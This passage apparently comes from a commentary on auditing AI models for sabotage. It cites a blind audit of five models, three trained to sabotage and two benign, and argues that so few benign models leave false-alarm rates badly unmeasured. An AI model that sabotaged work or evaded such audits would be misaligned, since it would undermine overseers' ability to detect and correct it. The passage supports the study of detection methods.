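They would also have to include harmless models and report the false alarms. Anthropic has run one such blind audit on five models, three trained to sabotage its work and two benign. It did not train the sabotaging models to hide, and two benign models are too few. Even if an auditor cleared both, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 per cent. The auditor would have to clear about 60 benign models without a mistake to show that the rate is below 5 per cent. If only 1 model in 100 is bad, a rate just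 under 5 per cent would still make most accusations false.
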